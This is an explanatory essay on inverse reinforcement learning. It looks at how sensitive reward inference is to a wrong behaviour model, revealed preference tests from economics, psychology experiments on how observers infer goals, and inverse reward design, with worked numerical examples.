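Even with a fixed planner, a test of Θ may show only how well it fits the person's behaviour. A Boltzmann-rational person has some chance of taking any cup, so no single choice contradicts Θ, and the most an observer can find is a poor fit, such as a fitted β close to zero. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure of how goal-directed a system is, either towards a single known utility function or towards a whole class of them. A low score for a class could mean that the person has a goal outside it or that she is not pursuing any goal very steadily.

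### How wrong can the behaviour model be?

The behaviour model has to come from somewhere other than the behaviour, and no simple formula describes people exactly, so it matters how much error in the model a learner can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) studies this mathematically for a learner that has unlimited data but assumes one behaviour model while the person follows another. The error counts as harmless if the learner still infers a reward function equivalent to the person's. Two reward functions are equivalent under the paper's looser definition if they have the same optimal policies, and under its stricter one if they rank all policies in the same order.

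An error is harmless exactly when the person behaves as the learner's model would predict for some reward function equivalent to hers. For example, a wrong value of β only changes the scale of the inferred rewards, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Skalse and Abate (2023) report in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* that models that assume people act optimally are highly sensitive to error, while the Boltzmann model tolerates at least moderate error. Maximal causal entropy, a third common model in which a person gets reward for keeping her actions varied as well as for reaching her goals, lies between the two.

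The Boltzmann model does fairly well on the looser definition because a learner that uses it settles on a reward function under which the person's most frequent action in each state is the best one. If that action really is the best, the learner finds the right optimal policies, even if the person's mistakes follow no Boltzmann pattern. But people who put off a tedious task on most days don't meet this condition, nor do people with a bad habit they would like to break.

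None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose a person can have a biscuit now or a slice of cake two steps later, and values the biscuit at 1 and the cake at 3. Her discount factor is 0.5, so the cake is worth 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 to her now. With β = 1, the log odds that she takes the biscuit are 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, so she takes it about 56% of the time. The learner has the correct β and biscuit value, but uses a discount factor of 0.9. The cake value c that fits her choices then satisfies 1 − 0.81c = 0.25, so c is about 0.93. The learner therefore infers that she slightly prefers the biscuit, and would give it to her if both were available immediately, though she values the cake three times as much.

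The learner's wrong model fits her choices perfectly, so the data don't reveal the error. This can happen beyond this example. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when the assumed decision model is wrong, the reward it implies is still well defined but need not be the person's own. Skalse and Abate find it somewhat surprising that the discount factor matters so much, since researchers often choose it rather arbitrarily. They also prove that none of the three models is robust to a wrong account of how actions lead to new states.

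Later results are more discouraging. Skalse shows that none of the three models is robust to small arbitrary changes in the person's policy, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes that very mild errors in the behaviour model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. The Boltzmann model still tolerates certain kinds of error, such as a wrong β, but not small errors in general. When a person takes two actions almost equally often, a tiny change in her behaviour can change which one looks better.

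The behaviour model matters just as much when people judge behaviour instead of producing it. Many systems learn rewards by asking someone which of two short clips she prefers, and they usually assume that she prefers the clip with the larger sum of rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox et al., 2022) proposes that people respond to regret, meaning how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available ones. Suppose one clip shows a robot walking towards the kettle and the other shows it walking away, and both end before it makes any tea. If only tea earns reward, both sums are zero, so the usual model predicts that she will be indifferent, while the regret model predicts that she will prefer the first clip. If she does prefer it, a learner that uses the usual model has to infer that she values walking towards kettles for its own sake. Knox and colleagues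 found that the regret model predicted real people's preferences better.

An observer could try to do without a fixed behaviour model. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training a system on examples of behaviour paired with the reward functions behind them, so that it learns from the data how the two are related, even when the behaviour is clumsy or deliberately communicative. Its experiments use simulated robot tasks. The method can handle behaviour that no simple formula describes, but someone has to supply the reward function for each training example. In a simulation, the researcher knows the reward function because she wrote it. For real people, whoever labels the examples has to judge what the people wanted, and those judgements introduce the normative assumptions.

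### What else could she have done?

A learner can also be wrong about a person's options. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye. She never noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. If a robot assumes she compared the two, it concludes that she likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

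Freedman and colleagues simulated a robot that was wrong about which options a person had. The person had a limited list of routes across a grid that contained lava and a goal worth 2 points, and she demonstrated one of them. The robot had her reward function among its candidates and assumed that she was Boltzmann-rational, though she in fact always took the best route on her list. Freedman and colleagues measured how much worse it did than an otherwise identical robot with the right list. The median loss was zero for every type of error they tried. When the robot's list included everything on hers plus a better route, the average loss was 0.23 points. When the robot's list included the better route but lacked some of the routes on hers, the average loss was 2.06 points, and the worst was nearly 25.

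The largest losses occur when the person's choice is, by her own preferences, the best of the options she has but the worst of those the robot thinks she has. Suppose a person dislikes sugar and can choose only between a cup with three spoonfuls and a cup with four. She takes three. If the robot believes that she chose among one, two and three spoonfuls, it concludes that she took the sweetest cup available. Suppose also that the robot has two candidate reward functions with equal priors, one that gains 1 point per spoonful and one that loses 1, and that β = 1. Its probability that she likes sugar rises to 0.88, whereas with the correct list of options it would fall to 0.27. If the robot believed that all four cups were available, the probability would be 0.73, which is less confident but still wrong.

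Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should lean towards assuming too many options. They also found that a robot tends to be overconfident when its list of options is too short and underconfident when it is too long. Most of their lists were random, unlike real people's blind spots. In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as someone might if she took "goal" to mean the end of the journey. The robot did not account for this, so it treated her long walk through lava as evidence about how much she minded lava, and lost 0.67 points.

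A person's choice sometimes shows the robot that its list of options is wrong. If the robot believes that one, two and three spoonfuls are the only options and a person takes the cup with four, it has seen something it considered impossible. Freedman and colleagues think it should then revert to some safe default behaviour. But the choice gives the robot no evidence about whether Θ is wrong.

### An exact test from economics

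In economics, a person's behaviour can refute a very large set of utility functions at once. Economists who know what she bought, the prices and how much she spent also know what else she could have afforded. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved which records of purchases a utility function can explain.

A person reveals a preference for one basket of goods over another if she buys the first when the second costs no more. The generalised axiom of revealed preference requires that if a chain of these preferences leads from basket X down to basket Y, she never buys Y when X is strictly cheaper. Afriat's theorem implies that a finite record of purchases satisfies this axiom exactly when there is a utility function, increasing in every good, under which each purchase was the best she could afford.

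Suppose a person spends £10 a week on tea and coffee. In the first week, a packet of tea costs £1 and a packet of coffee £2, and she buys two teas and four coffees. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and she buys four teas and two coffees. At the first week's prices, the second basket would have cost 4 × £1 + 2 × £2 = £8, leaving £2 to buy more. If more is always better, she must therefore prefer the first basket. At the second week's prices, the first basket would also have cost £8, so she must prefer the second. No utility function that increases in both goods can satisfy both preferences.

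The test works only because economists exclude some utility functions beforehand by requiring that more is better. Without this requirement, a utility function that gives every basket the same number would explain any purchases, just as the all-zero reward function fits every policy. (A slightly weaker requirement, that some small change to any basket would improve it, is enough.) The theorem also shows that some further restrictions don't make the test any stricter. If any increasing utility function explains a finite record of purchases, so does one with diminishing returns, and therefore no such record can show that a person's returns are not diminishing.

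The observer also needs budgets under which a violation is possible. If prices had stayed the same and the person had spent £20 in the second week, no pair of baskets could have violated the axiom, because the person could not have afforded the second basket in the first week.

Even this test assumes that the person knows the prices, that her tastes don't change between the weeks, and that she makes no mistakes. When people violate the axiom, economists often measure how badly by calculating how much every budget would have to shrink to remove the contradictions. In the example, both budgets would have to shrink by a fifth, to £8, which gives a score of 0.8, where 1 means perfect consistency.

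Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave such a test to more than a thousand members of a Dutch household panel. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one, chosen at random, would pay out. The average score was about 0.88. Scores varied a good deal within and between social groups, and people who scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 percent more household wealth.

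Choi and colleagues took the scores as a measure of how well people make decisions, rather than taking the violations as evidence that people's wants lie outside the set of increasing utility functions. That is a normative assumption. The link with wealth gives it some support, since there is no obvious reason why people with sensible but unusual wants should be poorer, but it does not rule out other explanations.

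Economists also have an explanation for inconsistent choices that involves no mistakes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare IRL with a branch of economics that estimates preferences from sequences of choices. In the economists' models, people choose optimally, but their choices look random to the researcher, who does not see everything that influences them. If these hidden influences have a particular distribution, the probability of each choice follows the same formula as for a Boltzmann-rational person. The two accounts can therefore fit the same data equally well, but a robot should act differently depending on which is true. If a tea drinker took coffee on Tuesday by mistake, the robot should have given her tea, but if she took it because she had slept badly, which the robot did not know, it should have let her have the coffee.

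Rawat and Rust explain that economists estimate preferences partly to predict how people will respond to changes that have no close precedent. One group, for example, estimated Danish car buyers' preferences to predict what would happen if Denmark cut its very high tax on new cars and raised its tax on petrol. If a government made such a change and buyers didn't respond as predicted, economists would know that something in the model was wrong, but the error could be in its account of buyers' preferences, their beliefs or how they choose.

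## Have sets of candidate goals been tested as models of human psychology?

When an economist's forecast of car sales fails, she learns something about the buyers only if she meant her utility functions to describe them. In psychology, a hypothesis space Θ can be used to make a claim about actors or about observers. The claim about actors is that some reward function in Θ motivates a person's actions. The claim about observers is that someone watching that person considers the candidates in Θ and weighs them against what the person does.

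A set of candidate goals can match the goals an observer considers without matching those of the person observed, or the reverse. Suppose a woman always takes the nearer of two cups, which happens to hold tea on seven days out of ten. Ben watches her, thinks only about which drink she likes, and grows confident that it is tea. A model whose only candidate goals are tea and coffee describes Ben very well and the woman badly, so a psychologist who tested it against Ben's judgements would find an excellent fit but learn nothing about why the woman takes the tea.

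Most of the experiments are about observers. Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum write in *Learning Structured Preferences* that models of this kind do not claim that people are rational, only that people's intuitive theory of mind, their everyday understanding of others' minds, assumes that they are.

### Three ways to explain a detour

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) open *Action understanding as inverse planning* with a woman who is walking down the street, stops, turns round and runs the other way. They turn three possible explanations into hypothesis spaces that an observer might have. In the first, she is heading erratically for one fixed goal, so every detour is noise. In the second, she has changed her mind, so the model lets her goal change after any step with a certain probability. In the third, she has finished an errand that nobody noticed, so the model gives her a fixed final goal and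 allows a subgoal on the way. All three models assume that she is Boltzmann-rational and that each step carries a penalty until she arrives.

Baker and colleagues tested the models on people who watched a dot, described to them as an intelligent alien, move through a simple maze. In one experiment, 16 participants saw 99 animations of an alien in a maze with three marked places. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each place was to be the alien's goal. In another, 16 participants saw a longer path and rated which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point on it. In the last, 23 participants watched an alien travel to one marked goal up to four times, then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point.

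Baker and colleagues also tested a rule of thumb that involves no planning, under which the goal is whatever the dot most recently moved towards. The table gives each model's correlation with participants' average judgements, calculated with a method that guards against overfitting.

| What the observer assumes | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
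| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal, perhaps with a subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The latest direction shows the goal | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The fixed-goal model did worst in every experiment. In the first, it fitted best when β was only 0.5, while the other models fitted best at 2 or 2.5. Bobu and colleagues' robots also estimated a low β when none of their candidate goals fitted.

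In the route experiment, the model with changing goals failed for a different reason. When an alien kept passing through the same out-of-the-way square, the model explained the detours as changes of goal and predicted more of them. Participants instead inferred that the alien meant to visit the square. They were surer of this when the detour was longer and when it recurred on paths from different starting points. They did not infer a subgoal when the alien had only walked round an obstacle, or when its paths shared no midpoint.

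An observer could explain any path perfectly by imagining enough subgoals. Bayes' rule limits this because the prior is spread over all the places where a subgoal could be. The maze in this experiment had 17 × 8 = 136 squares, and the best-fitting prior probability that an alien had a subgoal was 0.6. If this is divided evenly among the squares, each particular subgoal starts out about 90 times less probable than no subgoal. Suppose a detour through one square is 20 times as probable if the alien meant to go there. After one such path, the odds are still against the subgoal, at 20 to 90, but after two they are 400 to 90 in favour.

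The rule of thumb came within 0.01 of the best model in the first experiment, so most of the animations gave little basis for choosing between them. The useful ones had a gap in the wall. In these, an alien could walk all the way round the wall, although the gap was a short cut to B, until its latest steps pointed equally towards A and B. Participants then rated A nearly twice as likely as B to be its goal, apparently because an alien that wanted B would have used the gap. The rule uses only the latest step, so it rated the two about equally.

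These results are good evidence about the structure of observers' hypotheses, at least in mazes. They are weaker evidence about which candidates observers consider. In the first two experiments, participants did not have to think of any candidates, because they saw the goals on the screen and learned from the cover story that the aliens were heading for goals of this kind. In the route experiment the subgoals were not marked, but one of the two routes offered went through the relevant square. The correlations also describe the average of 16 or 23 people's ratings, which can follow Bayes' rule more closely than any one person's ratings do.

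Other work suggests that people assume from very early in life that others act rationally. Baker and colleagues describe studies in which infants of six to twelve months could infer an agent's surroundings, action or goal from the other two. In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman, Baker and colleagues extended inverse planning to social goals, such as helping or hindering someone trying to get up a hill, and found that it explained people's judgements better than simple visual cues did.

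Observers' judgements might also be indirect evidence about actors. Some psychologists think we understand other people by simulation, running our own planning on their situation. If so, an observer can probably attribute to others only goals that she could pursue herself. Others think we apply a theory of how people work, which could be wrong. Baker and colleagues, whose models fit either account, suggest measuring how observers plan their own way through a maze and checking whether those plans, run in reverse, predict how the same observers interpret others.

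### Wheels without a frame

Goals in a maze have a simple structure, but the value of many things depends on what else a person has. Bergen and colleagues asked whether observers allow for this. They borrowed three utility functions from economics, where A and B are quantities of two goods and α is a weight between 0 and 1:

- substitutes, such as two brands of cherry soda: u = αA + (1 − α)B
- complements, such as bicycle wheels and frames: u = min(αA, (1 − α)B)
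- Cobb–Douglas, such as days on a beach and days on a cruise: u = A^α × B^(1 − α)

With the Cobb–Douglas function, an extra beach day always improves the holiday, but by less and less unless the cruise gets longer too.

The same choice can support opposite predictions under different reward functions. Suppose a person chooses four of good A and two of good B over two of A and four of B. If the goods are brands of soda, she seems to like A better, so she should also choose nine of A and none of B over six of A and three of B. If A is wheels and B is frames, she has chosen parts for two bicycles over parts for one, so she should choose six wheels and three frames over nine wheels and no frames, which make no bicycles.

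Bergen and colleagues gave 480 people on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk scenarios of this kind. In each, a character chose between two bundles and then faced a new pair, and participants judged which of the new bundles the character should take. There were 11 scenarios, each with 16 sets of quantities. The model put nearly all its prior probability on the function that the researchers thought right for the scenario. It did not address how an observer would know that wheels go with frames.

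The intended function fitted people's judgements best in all four scenarios with substitutes and in three of the four with complements. In two of the three Cobb–Douglas scenarios, the substitutes function fitted better, and in the third the intended function tied with the complements function. Bergen and colleagues conclude that participants told complements from other goods, but that there was no evidence that they told substitutes from Cobb–Douglas goods. The data therefore did not require three kinds of function to describe what these observers had in mind.

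Two rules that do not calculate utilities also did well. One picks the bundle with more of whichever good the character seems to prefer, and the other picks the bundle whose proportions are closest to those of the first choice. In nine of the eleven scenarios, the better of these rules correlated with people's judgements at least as well as the best of the three utility functions. In favour of the utility functions, Bergen and colleagues point out that participants' judgements varied by degrees from one set of quantities to the next, while the rules only select a winner. The researchers tuned the parameters of both the rules and the utility model to the same judgements used to evaluate them, so neither was tested on new data.

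### Guessing a word from a few blocks

People who watch a stranger rarely have a list of her possible goals. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) observe that models of goal inference have mostly assumed a small, fixed set of goals and described how people choose among them, without explaining where the candidates come from. They propose a form of open-ended goal inference in which people generate a few candidates as they watch and discard those that stop making sense.

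Their test is a game called Block Words, in which someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word and an observer tries to guess it. The algorithm keeps a small number, N, of guesses in mind. After each move it does the following:

1. It proposes N new words by completing what is already there, much as a phone completes a half-typed word. It normally starts from the latest tower, so after seeing an *i* go on top of *n* and *k* it might propose "pink".
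2. It works out how someone spelling each new word would have moved the blocks so far. The word's weight is its prior probability times the probability of the observed moves, divided by the probability that the algorithm would have proposed it.
3. It multiplies the weight of each older guess by the probability of the latest move.
4. It draws N words from the whole collection in proportion to their weights, and merges any duplicates.

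The division in step 2 corrects for words that come to mind easily. If one word is four times as likely to be proposed as an equally good one, it will turn up four times as often, so each appearance should count a quarter as much. The correction balances this difference over many draws but not when N is 2, and then an early guess can displace a better one.

Suppose the next move puts a *t* on the *p*. Completion alone still favours "pink", since *p* is still a good way to finish *ink*. But someone spelling "pink" would now have to take the *t* off, so steps 3 and 4 will probably remove the guess.

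For comparison, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran an exact Bayesian model, which considers from the outset every English word that the blocks could spell. Each scenario had between 145 and 807 such words, and the model has to plan for each of them. They also ran a model that only completes words, without checking whether the moves make sense.

They recruited 100 participants and gave each 8 of the 16 scenarios. Participants knew only that the goal was an English word of three to eight letters. At each pause, they could type as many guesses as they liked and remove old ones. A correct answer earned a bonus of 10 cents divided by the number of guesses. In some scenarios, completing the latest tower was enough to find the word, and in others the moves ruled out tempting completions. In "garden path" scenarios, the first moves looked like the beginning of a word but only cleared blocks out of the way.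 The remaining scenarios had rare or long words, such as "chump".

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared a model with people by measuring the overlap between their probability distributions over words. They added up the smaller of the two probabilities for each word and divided by the sum of the larger ones. If people split their guesses evenly between "pink" and "sink", and a model splits evenly between "pink" and "link", the overlap is 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues preferred this to a correlation, which would make the two distributions look similar merely because both give zero to hundreds of other words.

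The propose-and-filter algorithm overlapped with people's guesses by 0.33 to 0.36, depending on N, and did best with N = 2. The exact model scored 0.31 and completion alone scored 0.30 to 0.32. Guesses from two random halves of the participants overlapped by 0.44, which is a rough ceiling for any model. With N = 2 the algorithm also came closest to matching how much people's guesses varied. In one garden path, both the people and the algorithm kept guessing "atom" and "custom" after the moves had suggested them.

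The differences between the models are small, and some of the researchers' choices may have affected them. The researchers fitted the parameters to the same guesses they used for the comparison. They fitted the prior and the planning model using exact inference, which should if anything have helped the exact model, but the algorithm then had additional settings to tune. The algorithm's lead depends on how it makes proposals. When it completed a randomly chosen tower instead of the latest one, its overlap at N = 2 fell to 0.29, below the exact model's. The researchers also excluded about a fifth of the responses, mostly from people who added guesses but never removed any. They reasonably took this as a failure to follow the instructions, but people who did not filter their guesses would behave the same way.

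The clearest evidence for filtering comes from the scenarios in which the moves ruled out tempting words. Participants there were considerably more accurate than the model that only completes words, so they must have used the moves to reject some completions. They plausibly also start from a handful of completions rather than the whole dictionary, but the evidence for this rests on narrower differences.

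If this account is right, an observer's Θ has two layers: the words she could in principle come up with, which the instructions had limited to English, and the few she has in mind at the moment. She cannot guess a word from the first layer until she thinks of it, but it can still come to mind after the next move, whereas a candidate with a zero prior stays ruled out.

### What moves bees, arms and players

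According to a summary on LessWrong, Russell's first reason for posing the problem of inverse reinforcement learning, in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), was that the reward functions of humans and animals are not directly visible. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives the example of a foraging bee. Biologists had modelled bees as though nectar were the only reward, but a bee might weigh nectar against distance, time and the danger from wind and predators, and nobody could work out those weights by reasoning alone.

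Suppose a bee's reward is the nectar in a flower minus w times its distance in metres. The bee usually flies 100 metres to a flower with 2 units of nectar instead of 20 metres to one with 1 unit. Then 2 − 100w is greater than 1 − 20w, so w is below 0.0125. But it usually prefers the flower at 20 metres to one with 3 units at 200 metres, so w is above 0.0111. If the reward has this form, these two comparisons narrow w to a small range.

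*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Collective Animal Movement* (2020) applies the idea to guppies in a tank. The method compares how the animals move with how they would move if they exerted no control, and treats the difference as a penalty that they are willing to accept. The guppies valued moving as a group more than heading for shelter. The study used real animals, but it ranked only the considerations that the researchers had built in.

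Researchers who study human movement have compared rival sets of candidates more directly. When a person reaches for a cup, her arm could take countless paths, and scientists have proposed many costs that the brain might be minimising, such as jerkiness, torque or energy. Most of these proposals agreed with the data their proponents had. In *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011) asked people to reach for a target without prescribing which point on it to touch, so that each cost predicted a different end point as well as a different path. They then searched for the mixture of costs that best reproduced the average movements. A combination of the mechanical work of the muscles and the smoothness of the joints' motion did better than any single cost. The experiment could have counted against any candidate on their list, though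 the true cost may still lie outside it.

Experiments on people playing games are harder to interpret. *Reward Shaping for Human Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) inferred reward functions from two expert players of a game in which every target was worth one point. If an expert always went for nearby targets first, the method would assign those targets a high reward, even though the expert presumably wanted points and chose nearby targets to get them quickly. The researchers doubt that the functions represent reward in the ordinary sense, and prefer to treat them "simply as information about behavior". They still used the functions to change the targets' point values in a treatment meant to help other players learn.

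The opposite problem arises when people do not care about the reward that an experimenter has set. *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes this point about risky choices, which depend on a person's state of mind as well as the payoffs. A player may also misunderstand the task. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) tries to infer an agent's own model of its task from its behaviour. Its test task, borrowed from neuroscience, is catching fireflies in virtual reality. A player who misjudges how far she has moved will stop in the wrong place even though she wants to reach the firefly. The tests used simulated agents, so they can show that the method recovers beliefs that a programmer put there, but not that people have beliefs of that form.

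*Goals as reward-producing programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025) studies goals that people set themselves. Participants explored a simulated room full of objects and invented single-player games with rules for scoring. The researchers wrote each game as a short program that awards points based on the player's actions. A program can require that one thing happen before another, or that something stay true throughout, which a weighted sum of features of the current state cannot do. The space of such programs is unlimited in size, and a machine can use it to generate new games.

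This is unusually direct evidence about the form of people's goals, because the participants stated them. But it covers only goals that people can write down as rules, which are perhaps the easiest kind to turn into programs. A person who invents a game about throwing balls into a bin may also want to pass the time or impress the experimenter, and those goals aren't in the program.

### Can a free choice of candidates fail?

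Critics of Bayesian models in psychology doubt that fits like these mean much. Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, compare Bayes' rule to counting votes. Each hypothesis starts with votes from the prior and gains more with every observation, and the one with the most votes wins. The counting is trivial, so the interesting predictions come from the choice of hypotheses and priors, for which modellers often have no independent evidence. Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, argue that modellers can alter the priors, likelihoods and utility functions in so many ways after seeing the data that the models become unfalsifiable, and that simpler, non-Bayesian models usually predict as well.

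Ben's judgements show how this could happen. Suppose a psychologist models him with the tea and coffee candidates and β = 1. After one tea, Ben gives a probability of 0.9 that the woman prefers tea. The model fits if his prior was 0.77. If he had said 0.5, it would have fitted with a prior of 0.27, so his first answer cannot count against the model. His second answer can, because with a prior of 0.77 he should say 0.96 after another tea. If he says 0.9 again, no prior over the two candidates fits both answers. But the psychologist can then add a third candidate, on which the woman repeats whatever she had last time. Both answers fit again if Ben gave that candidate a probability of about 0.06 after the first tea.

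Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* that Bowers and Davis misdescribe the aims of the work and do not compare it with any specific alternative. In their view, modellers calculate what an ideal reasoner would conclude from certain assumptions, then use people's answers to find out which assumptions people bring to a problem. Modellers do not generally claim that people are optimal, they say. They add that one experiment could not refute the Bayesian framework as a whole, but that particular models within it make definite predictions. Bowers and Davis answered that many Bayesian researchers do seem to claim that people perform near-optimally, and to be describing how the mind computes.

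The reply works better for some goal experiments than for others. Baker and colleagues' model with changing goals has only two adjustable numbers to match ratings of 99 animations, so nobody could have tuned it into agreement the way the psychologist tuned Ben's prior. Bergen and colleagues chose the Cobb–Douglas function in advance and people's judgements contradicted its prediction, which shows that a hypothesis space can fail in practice.

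The critics have a stronger case about the changes between experiments. In Baker and colleagues' first two experiments, the mazes were the same, but the best β fell from 2 to 0.5 and the best probability of a change of goal rose from 0.25 to 0.65. They suggest that the second cover story, in which scientists are "not sure how the aliens decide where to go", made participants expect noisier aliens, and that judging a past goal is harder. Both explanations are sensible, but Baker and colleagues proposed them after seeing the result. The third experiment needed a different hypothesis space altogether.

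Baker and colleagues do offer a check on this last change. Without using participants' answers, they calculated how probable each model made the aliens' movements in each experiment. The model with changing goals made them most probable in the first two experiments and the model with subgoals did so in the third, and these models also best matched the participants' answers. People may therefore choose a class of goals to suit what they see, as an ideal learner would. This answers the objection that the modellers picked whichever space suited the answers, but not the objection that they wrote all of the spaces themselves.

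### A test that Θ could fail

The philosopher Karl Popper used the term "risky test" for a test that a theory would probably fail if it were false. To test a set of candidate reward functions this way, researchers need a situation in which every candidate predicts much the same behaviour and a reasonable rival predicts something else. They also have to settle the set, the prior and β before they see the data.

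For example, the bee's choices put w between 0.0111 and 0.0125. For every weight in that range, a flower with 1 unit of nectar at 20 metres is better than one with 4 units at 500 metres, by at least 2.3 units. A flight to the far flower could still be due to noise, so the experimenter should measure the noise separately, by offering flowers at equal distances that differ only in their nectar. If that gives β = 1, the bee should choose the far flower no more than about 9% of the time. If it goes there on most trials, no weight in the set can explain its choices, even with the measured noise.

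The experimenter still assumes that bees prefer more nectar and know what each flower holds. She can check the second assumption by letting the bee visit both flowers beforehand. The first is a normative assumption that few people would dispute.

A similar test would suit the expert players, whose targets were all worth one point. In a layout where taking the nearest target first lowers the total score, they should still take it first if they value closeness for its own sake, but go past it if they only want points. The test would need players who can see that the longer route earns more points, and a separate measure of how often they misjudge a route.

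Testing whether observers consider only a fixed set of goals would require goals outside that set. In Block Words, the person stacking the blocks could spell a surname or a word in another language, with no instruction that the goal must be an English word. If observers consider only the words in a dictionary, they should become more confident of some wrong word as the tower grows, like the robot that completed the wrong shape. If they instead say that the goal is none of the words they can think of, a model of them needs a way to doubt the whole list, which the exact Bayesian model and the propose-and-filter algorithm both lack.

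## Where do the candidates come from, and who chooses them?

In Block Words, the researchers chose the candidates by telling observers that the goal was an English word. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), somebody also decides what the hypothesis space Θ contains. The designer may write the candidates herself, or they may come from recordings of other people, the design of a neural network or a theory of motivation. In those latter cases, it is harder to see who chose what.

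### What the designer thinks of

In most robot studies the designer picks the features by hand, usually because she knows the task. Abbeel and Ng took their driving features from what drivers plainly care about, such as speed and following distance. For an arm carrying coffee, Bobu and colleagues used its distance from the table and from the laptop. Such a list is short, so the learner needs little data, and the designer can check what each feature means. But writing rewards by hand takes a lot of work, and Juechems and Summerfield note in *Where does value come from?* (2019) that it does not scale to real-world settings.

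A designer also tends to list only what matters in the situations she has in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She expects the robot to meet only dirt and grass, so her reward function covers only those. The robot then comes across lava, for which the function gives no sensible value. If the robot follows the function literally, it may drive straight in.

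Their remedy is to treat the reward function that Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants. They call it a proxy, and call the problem of working back from it inverse reward design. They assume that Alice is more likely to write a proxy if it makes the robot do well, by her true standards, in the environment she was thinking of. If w is a candidate for her true weights, then

P(proxy | w) ∝ exp(β × w·φ̃)

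Here φ̃ lists the expected feature totals when the robot follows the proxy in that environment, and β measures how good a designer she is. To get a probability, the robot divides by the sum of the same expression over all the proxies she could have written.

Alice's environment contained no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever proxy she writes. The lava weight therefore drops out of the formula, and her choice of proxy gives the robot no information about it. If the robot's prior gives equal probability to lava weights of 10, 0 and −10, the three are still equally probable after it reads Alice's proxy.

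This uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose that crossing one cell of lava saves four steps, and each step loses 1 point. The average lava weight is 0, so crossing gains 4 points on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot cautious. It samples weights from its beliefs and picks the path whose lowest score under any of them is highest. Crossing the lava could leave it 6 points worse off than going round, so it goes round.

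This caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that Alice would like, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. The worst case also depends on what the robot compares a path with. In their preliminary tests, the robot did best when it compared paths with the average path in the environment Alice had planned for, so her expectations shaped both the robot's features and the baseline it used.

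"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on simulated grids. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps had lava in 5% of cells. Robots that used inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally. This held even in a harder version, where the robot had no lava feature and received 50 raw measurements for each cell. A program fitted the proxy to 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target cells. Many reward functions on the raw measurements gave similar values to those samples but different values to lava, so the robot was uncertain about the value of lava.

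When the robot instead sorted each cell into one of Alice's categories first, every method did worse. The robot misclassified some lava cells as targets and then had no way to tell that they might be dangerous. Raw measurements gave it a wider set of candidate reward functions than Alice's categories did.

However, the list of measurements and the form of the reward stay fixed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not expect the method to work well unless the prior covers something close to the true reward function. Their example is a robot that receives only the colour of each cell, as amounts of red, green and blue. Suppose lava is pure red, grass is pure green, and the target is yellow, which is full red plus full green. If the reward is a weighted sum of the colours, the target's reward is the sum of the rewards for lava and grass. No choice of weights can then give lava and grass negative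 rewards and the target a positive one.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, assumes only that the robot has a prior over the space of true reward functions and can approximately calculate with it. The designer can therefore choose a much richer space, but she still has to choose one. The experiments in the 2017 paper used simulated designers. A real designer may make systematic errors, which the formula does not allow for, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list studies with real people as future work.

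### Houses that other people built

A designer can collect goals from other people instead of inventing them. In the Minecraft assistance game of Laidlaw and colleagues, a goal is a full plan of a house, with one of ten block types (including air) in every cell of an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. The plans come from an earlier project in which researchers asked people to build any house they liked and recorded the results. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank houses that were up to twice as large as the grid allowed, and set some houses aside for testing.

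The recorded houses determine which of the more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals the assistant expects. Any arrangement of blocks is a possible goal, including a boat or a giant letter A. But the assistant trains only on houses, so if someone were building a boat, it would probably keep trying to add walls and a roof. The people who built the houses supplied most of the content of its expectations, within limits set by the researchers who asked for houses.

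The assistant shares the player's reward, which is 1 point for each action that brings the building closer to the plan and −1 for each that takes it further away. Considering one block alone, the assistant gains on average by placing the block when it is more than 50% sure the block is right. It learns to predict the plan from the player's actions, then searches ahead through possible moves, as chess programs do.

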